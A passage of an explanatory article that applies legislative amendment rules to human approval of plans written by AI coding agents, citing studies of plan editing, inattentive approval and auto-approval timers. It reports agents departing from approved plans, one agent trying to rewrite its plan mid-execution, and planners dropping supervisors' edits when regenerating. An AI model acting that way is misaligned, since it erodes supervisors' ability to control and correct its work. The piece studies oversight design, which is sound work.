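| Leaders' promises | While the leader keeps them | No change | No change | Only by Reid's 2013 pledge |
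| Four reserved amendments | Yes, if the leader uses the special motion | After cloture, but those off the subject need 60 votes | No change | No change |
| One amendment each | Yes, unless allies fill the tree or a blocker closes the places that matter | No change | No change | No change |
| Reconciliation votes | Yes | Yes, but leaders can narrow the bill so that amendments need 60 votes | No change | No change |
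| 2008 cap on Article 49.3 | No change | Better on most ordinary bills, though the blocked vote remains | Lower on most ordinary bills, unchanged on budgets | Better on most ordinary bills |
| Repeal of Article 49.3 | No change | Better, though the blocked vote remains | Lower, though informal threats remain | Better, though the government keeps other ways to move last |
| Amended text as the fallback | No change | No change | No change | Yes, unless the approvers agree to give them up |

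## Apply the checks to plans written by AI systems

Many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, write a plan that a supervisor must approve before they act. If the supervisor can also change the plan, they hold an amendment right. The planner, the part of the system that writes the plan, is the proposer, and the supervisor is the approver. If the supervisor refuses the plan, the usual fallback is that the agent leaves things as they are.

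A majority leader both drafts a text and controls how it comes to a vote. With an AI agent, the planner writes the steps, but the operator (the company or person who deploys the system) decides how supervisors see, edit and approve them. A setting can therefore keep a supervisor's edit from reaching a planner that would have followed it.

### How current agents show their plans

Coding agents have made plan approval routine. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, explores a project by reading files and running commands, then writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent normally cannot edit the code until the user approves. The user can ask for changes in the chat or rewrite the plan in a text editor. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) reports that the agent keeps the plan in a file and reads that file back when it starts work. A direct edit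 should therefore reach the agent word for word.

Other products have users request changes by chat. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* describes how users of Jules, another coding agent, comment in a chat box and then click to approve. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* points users of Deep Research, a Gemini tool that searches the web and writes a report, to a button labeled "Edit plan". Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* explains that the button opens a chat. Each suggestion there produces a revised plan, so the user only requests the edit and the planner makes it.

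The system that Microsoft researchers describe in *Magentic-UI* (2025) shows its plan as a list of steps that users can edit directly before accepting it. The researchers reasoned that users may know how a task should be done and may sometimes plan better than the agent. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan mode for Excel, which Microsoft has since released.

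The agents also differ in what they do when nobody answers:

| Agent | How a user changes the plan | What happens if the user does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Edits the text, or asks in the chat | The agent waits |
| Excel plan mode (prototype) | Edits, adds, removes or reorders steps, or asks in the chat | The agent waits |
| Deep Research | Asks in the chat | The agent waits for a click on "Start research" |
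| Jules | Asks in the chat | A timer approves the plan if the user has left the page |
| Devin | Asks for changes | The agent goes ahead after 30 seconds |

Devin is a coding agent from Cognition. The 30 seconds are only the default, and Cognition's *Interactive Planning* advises users to switch on "Wait for my approval" for complex tasks.

Approving the plan is increasingly the last decision a user makes. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscriptions have started in auto mode, in which an automatic check replaces most requests for permission. When Claude Code finishes a plan, the first option it offers is to approve the plan and continue in auto mode, and a user who chooses that option may hear nothing more about the individual steps.

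### How often people change plans, and whether it helps

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of requests for a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rejected plans are probably requests for changes, because the option for refusing a plan is "No, keep planning". The 39 per cent figure may also miss users who rewrite a plan in the text editor and then approve it. It doesn't show what changes people asked for or whether the next version included them.

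Some users approve everything in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions and experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

A high approval rate can mean that the plans are good or that nobody is reading them. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) mentions that engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans written by a coding system called HULA. Six of the ten software practitioners interviewed for the paper described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or waving them through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One of the ten skipped a section that would have saved 30 minutes during deployment if they had read it. Another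 said that repeated confirmations had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

Anthropic measured this kind of inattention to single commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one routine permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing such requests, and they concern commands rather than plans. But a planner that returns a new version after every edit also requests approval repeatedly.

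*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether editing plans improves results. The researchers gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones, wrote a plan for each task. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 edited at least one.

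On average, editing made the plans slightly worse. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and in the groups that could edit, the average ratings of the three correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the agent reached the right result in 89 to 95 per cent of cases without editing and in 75 to 82 per cent with it.

Editing clearly improved only one flawed plan, the one for exchanging currency. The planner had put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Participants could fix this by splitting the step. Between 10 and 13 per cent of those who could edit got the right result, compared with none of those who could not.

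Most participants did not spot the flaws. Among those who could not edit, 79 to 97 per cent trusted a flawed plan to produce a correct outcome, depending on the task and the group. The participants were paid, recruited online, and working on tasks they had not chosen. People who supervise their own work have more at stake and know more about what they want, so they may do better.

Two smaller studies gave people more realistic tasks. In one, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) asked 16 researchers to work on questions from their own projects using *Cocoa*, a system in which a person and an agent write a plan together and can revise it while carrying it out. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and added 12. They rated Cocoa easier to steer than a chat version of the same agent (a median of 4 out of 5 against 3), but not significantly more useful.

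Kumar and colleagues compared their Excel plan mode with a version that started work at once. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan. Participants preferred the plan mode, but the workbooks they produced with it were not notably different from those they produced without it. The researchers attribute the benefits mainly to features such as the clarifying questions the agent asks before it writes the plan. A user who answers these questions influences the draft and may have less to amend.

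Both studies are too small to rule out a moderate improvement, but they suggest that people can feel more in control without getting a better result. A supervisor's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an amendment right works.

### The four checks on an editable plan

A plan can leave out the choices that matter even if users can edit every line. The Excel planner had instructions to write at most seven one-sentence steps and to leave out technical details. This keeps the plan readable, and users can add whatever they like, but they can't change a choice they don't know the agent is making. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan that overlooked a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan would have alerted a reader to the restriction.

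A supervisor who types into the plan changes it directly. One who asks for changes in a chat lets the planner choose which to include, as a blocked vote lets the French government choose which amendments to keep. Unlike a French deputy, the supervisor can ask again, but they have to notice that a change is missing, and a rewritten plan may differ in places they never mentioned. *Plover* (2026), a paper about an agent that operates software through its windows and buttons, draws on observations from a six-person study to recommend that users be able to edit one step without regenerating the whole plan and see clearly how a new version differs from the old one.

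An approval can also bundle two decisions, as a single vote on several clauses does. When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how closely to supervise the work. One option approves the plan with less supervision, and another approves the same plan but lets the user review each edit to the code. Users therefore don't have to accept less supervision to get a plan they like, as they would if the operator offered only the first option.

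Refusing a plan takes time even when the agent keeps the work it has done. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers compare Waypoint, their tool for reviewing plans in detail, with the standard plan modes of two coding agents. Reviewing and revising took about 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 without. With Waypoint, participants reported more control and directed more of their changes at what the software should do and how to test it. A supervisor with dozens of plans to review could not spend 18 minutes on each.

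Devin and Jules treat silence as approval, as Article 49.3 does, so a plan can pass while its supervisor is away. Google presents this as a convenience because users don't have to watch the screen. This default is reasonable when the work is easy to undo, as a code change often is before anyone adopts it, but much less reasonable when the agent is about to delete something.

An edit that gets into the plan can still be lost before or while the agent carries it out. When a user's edit changes the direction of a plan in Cocoa, the system replaces the later steps, presumably discarding any edits already made to them. It did this 14 times in the study, and some participants wanted to keep the old steps. The Excel prototype protects the plan during execution by having one agent write it and another, which can read the plan but not rewrite it, carry it out. The researchers separated the two after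 a single agent sometimes tried to edit the plan while executing it.

An AI system's actions may not match its plan, even when the plan stays unchanged. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still produced the wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a wrong detail or failed to find a valid action. Participants could not revise the plan once execution had begun. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent given different plans in its instructions. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations, and the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Felder and colleagues cite a similar analysis of 16,991 runs, which found that agents often departed from their plans. The two analyses may share data.

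It helps to separate failures caused by the operator's settings from those caused by the planner's writing. The operator sets which fields are open, whether edits go into the text or through a chat, how long the agent waits and what silence means. The planner decides how to divide the work into steps, how much detail to give and how to word a revision. When an edit disappears, it can be hard to tell which is responsible. One test is to repeat the edit under the same settings with a different model. If it disappears again, the settings are the likelier cause.

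### An audit of a 12-step plan

Suppose a company wants an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The planner spends 40 minutes examining the old database and proposes this:

| Step | Action | Can the supervisor edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count the tables and records in the old database | No |
| 2 | Set up the new database | No |
| 3 | Copy the table structure | No |
| 4 | Test the website's connection to the new database | No |
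| 5 | Schedule the move for Friday at 6 p.m. | Yes, the time |
| 6 | Send customers a notice | Yes, the wording |
| 7 | Block changes to the old database | No |
| 8 | Copy the records | No |
| 9 | Check that the number of records matches | No |
| 10 | Connect the website to the new database | No |
| 11 | Delete the old database | No |
| 12 | Email a report | Yes, the recipients |

The system treats the plan as approved after ten minutes. After each edit, the planner rewrites the whole plan. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the system discards it along with the planner's findings.

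The supervisor wants four changes. The move should start on Sunday at 2 a.m., when few customers are online. The notice should mention that the site will be down for four hours. Step 9 should compare the contents of 1,000 records, because counting records wouldn't reveal a damaged phone number. The company should keep the old database for 30 days before deleting it.

The last two changes are impossible because steps 9 and 11 are locked. If the copy damages some phone numbers, the count in step 9 will still match and step 11 will delete the only good version. The three open steps allow changes that have little effect on the result, like the places left open by a blocker amendment in the US Senate. The operator can fix this by opening all the steps and letting the supervisor add new ones. If company policy requires a step such as encrypting the records, the operator can lock that step and give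 the reason.

The supervisor changes the time to Sunday, and the next version of the plan includes the change. The design still fails the second check, because the planner wrote that version and could have left the change out. Putting the supervisor's words directly into the plan would fix this. If they cause a problem, such as a start time before the notice goes out, the planner can add a comment and leave the decision to the supervisor.

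The timer is a bigger problem. A supervisor who reads one step per minute has read ten steps when the ten minutes run out, and hasn't reached the one that deletes the old database. Restarting the clock for each new version doesn't help a supervisor who has to reread the whole plan. The safest fix is for the agent to wait for an answer. If waiting would waste too much time, the operator could let steps 1 to 4 run without approval, since they leave the old database unchanged, and require a decision before the rest. The Excel prototype's button for running only part of a plan would work for this.

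Losing the 40 minutes of findings is a penalty for refusing, because staying on the old server would not by itself cause the loss. The system could save the findings and use them for the next plan.

The fourth check fails when the supervisor adds the four hours to the notice, because the next version includes the new sentence but moves the start time back to Friday. Suppose each rewrite always includes the latest edit and has a 90 per cent chance of keeping each earlier one, independently of the others. With two edits, the chance that both are in the final plan is 90 per cent. If the operator opened every step to edits but the system still rewrote the plan after each one, the supervisor could make all four changes, one at a time. The first would have to survive three rewrites, the second two and the third one, so the chance of keeping all four would be 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Fixing only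 the first check would therefore put more edits at risk of being lost.

To fix a failure of the fourth check, the planner should change only the edited step and any steps that depend on it, and the system should mark what changed. *Approve AI coding plan before execution*, the documentation for the open-source review tool Plannotator, advises users to treat a changed plan as a new proposal and decide again. If the supervisor rejects the planner's changes, the supervisor's edited version should stand. The agent should then work from a copy it can't alter, and the system should compare the agent's actions with that copy.

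| Check | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supervisor edit what matters? | Fails: nine steps are locked, including the data check and the deletion | Open all steps and allow new ones |
| Who picks the edits? | Fails: the planner writes every new version, though it included both edits | Put edits straight into the plan and let the planner comment |
| What does refusal cost? | Fails: silence means approval, and refusing discards 40 minutes of findings | Wait for an answer before step 5 and save the findings |
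| Do edits survive? | Fails: the second edit undid the first | Change only what depends on the edit, show the differences and lock the approved copy |

The operator can make all four repairs without a better planner. A better planner might have written a stronger step 9, but the supervisor would still need to be able to change that step.

### How far the analogy goes

Harry Reid filled the amendment tree to keep other senators' amendments out. An AI planner that undoes a user's edit and puts the move back to Friday may simply have rewritten the plan from the original request. The checks still work because they depend on what happened to the edit, whatever the motive. Even if the lost edits were mostly ones that contradicted the first draft, that wouldn't prove a motive, because the same model working from the same request would tend to produce a similar draft again.

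Intent does affect how much the supervisor stands to lose. In the worked example, the right to amend was worth 30 points against a proposer who wanted 90. A planner that tries to give the supervisor the 50 they want will sometimes aim too high or too low. If it is equally likely to propose 30, 50 or 70, the supervisor would accept any of them over the fallback of 20, and the right to amend is worth about 13 points on average. The numbers from the legislative examples therefore don't apply here, even where the procedures look alike.

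Remedies that rely on incentives don't work on the planner either. Bad publicity can make a prime minister hesitate to use Article 49.3, but there is little reason to expect it to affect how a model rewrites step 5. It might affect the operator, who chooses settings deliberately, usually to save time.

Unlike a minority senator, a supervisor can reword the request, send the plan back as often as they like, stop the agent halfway, try another agent or do the job by hand. These options make a take-it-or-leave-it choice much less binding. They help less once the agent has done something irreversible, and a supervisor who isn't the operator may not control the settings. An employee whose company has set a ten-minute timer is in a position closer to a French deputy's. Anthropic says that an organization's administrators can choose which mode Claude Code sessions start in and can remove auto mode.

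When Reid filled the tree, Republican senators noticed at once and challenged him on the floor. But a supervisor often works alone, and there may be nobody else to notice that Sunday has become Friday. Displaying the differences between versions can partly make up for this. A second AI reviewer might help too. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 per cent reduction in task failures after Jules began using one on plans that no human approves. That shows the reviewer can improve plans, but not that it would catch a missing edit.

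Another difference is that an edit to a plan can be wrong. In the worked example, 50 is the right result because the deciding approver wants it. An alarm has a correct time, and editing made the agent less likely to set it. So the case for protecting edits is strongest where the decision depends on the supervisor's preferences or private knowledge, like how long to keep the old database. If the system can test the answer, it should warn the supervisor before following an edit that fails.

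Some of these lessons have direct evidence from AI systems, while others rest on the comparison with legislatures:

| Lesson | Basis |
|---|---|
| People often approve without reading closely | AI evidence: interviews about plans and Anthropic's test with single commands |
| Being able to edit does not ensure a better result | AI evidence: He and colleagues, with some support from the Cocoa and Excel studies |
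| Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it | AI evidence, though mostly not about plans that people had edited |
| Rewriting a plan can remove earlier edits | Partly AI evidence: Cocoa replaces later steps, but Feng and colleagues did not count lost edits |
| Silence as approval lets plans run unread | Mostly reasoning from Article 49.3; the timers exist, but their effect is unmeasured |
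| Open steps can be the ones that matter least | Analogy with the blocker amendment |
| A planner that chooses among edits can leave out the important ones | Analogy with the blocked vote |
| If the supervisor refuses a rewrite, the edited plan should stand | Analogy with votes on a final text |

Operators may already have the records to replace some of the analogies with evidence. Anthropic's *Plan mode*, part of a training course, describes keeping a log of each plan, its revisions and who accepted them. An operator could use such a log to count how many of the supervisors' edits appear in the approved plan, then compare that plan with the agent's actions to see how many of those edits the agent carried out.
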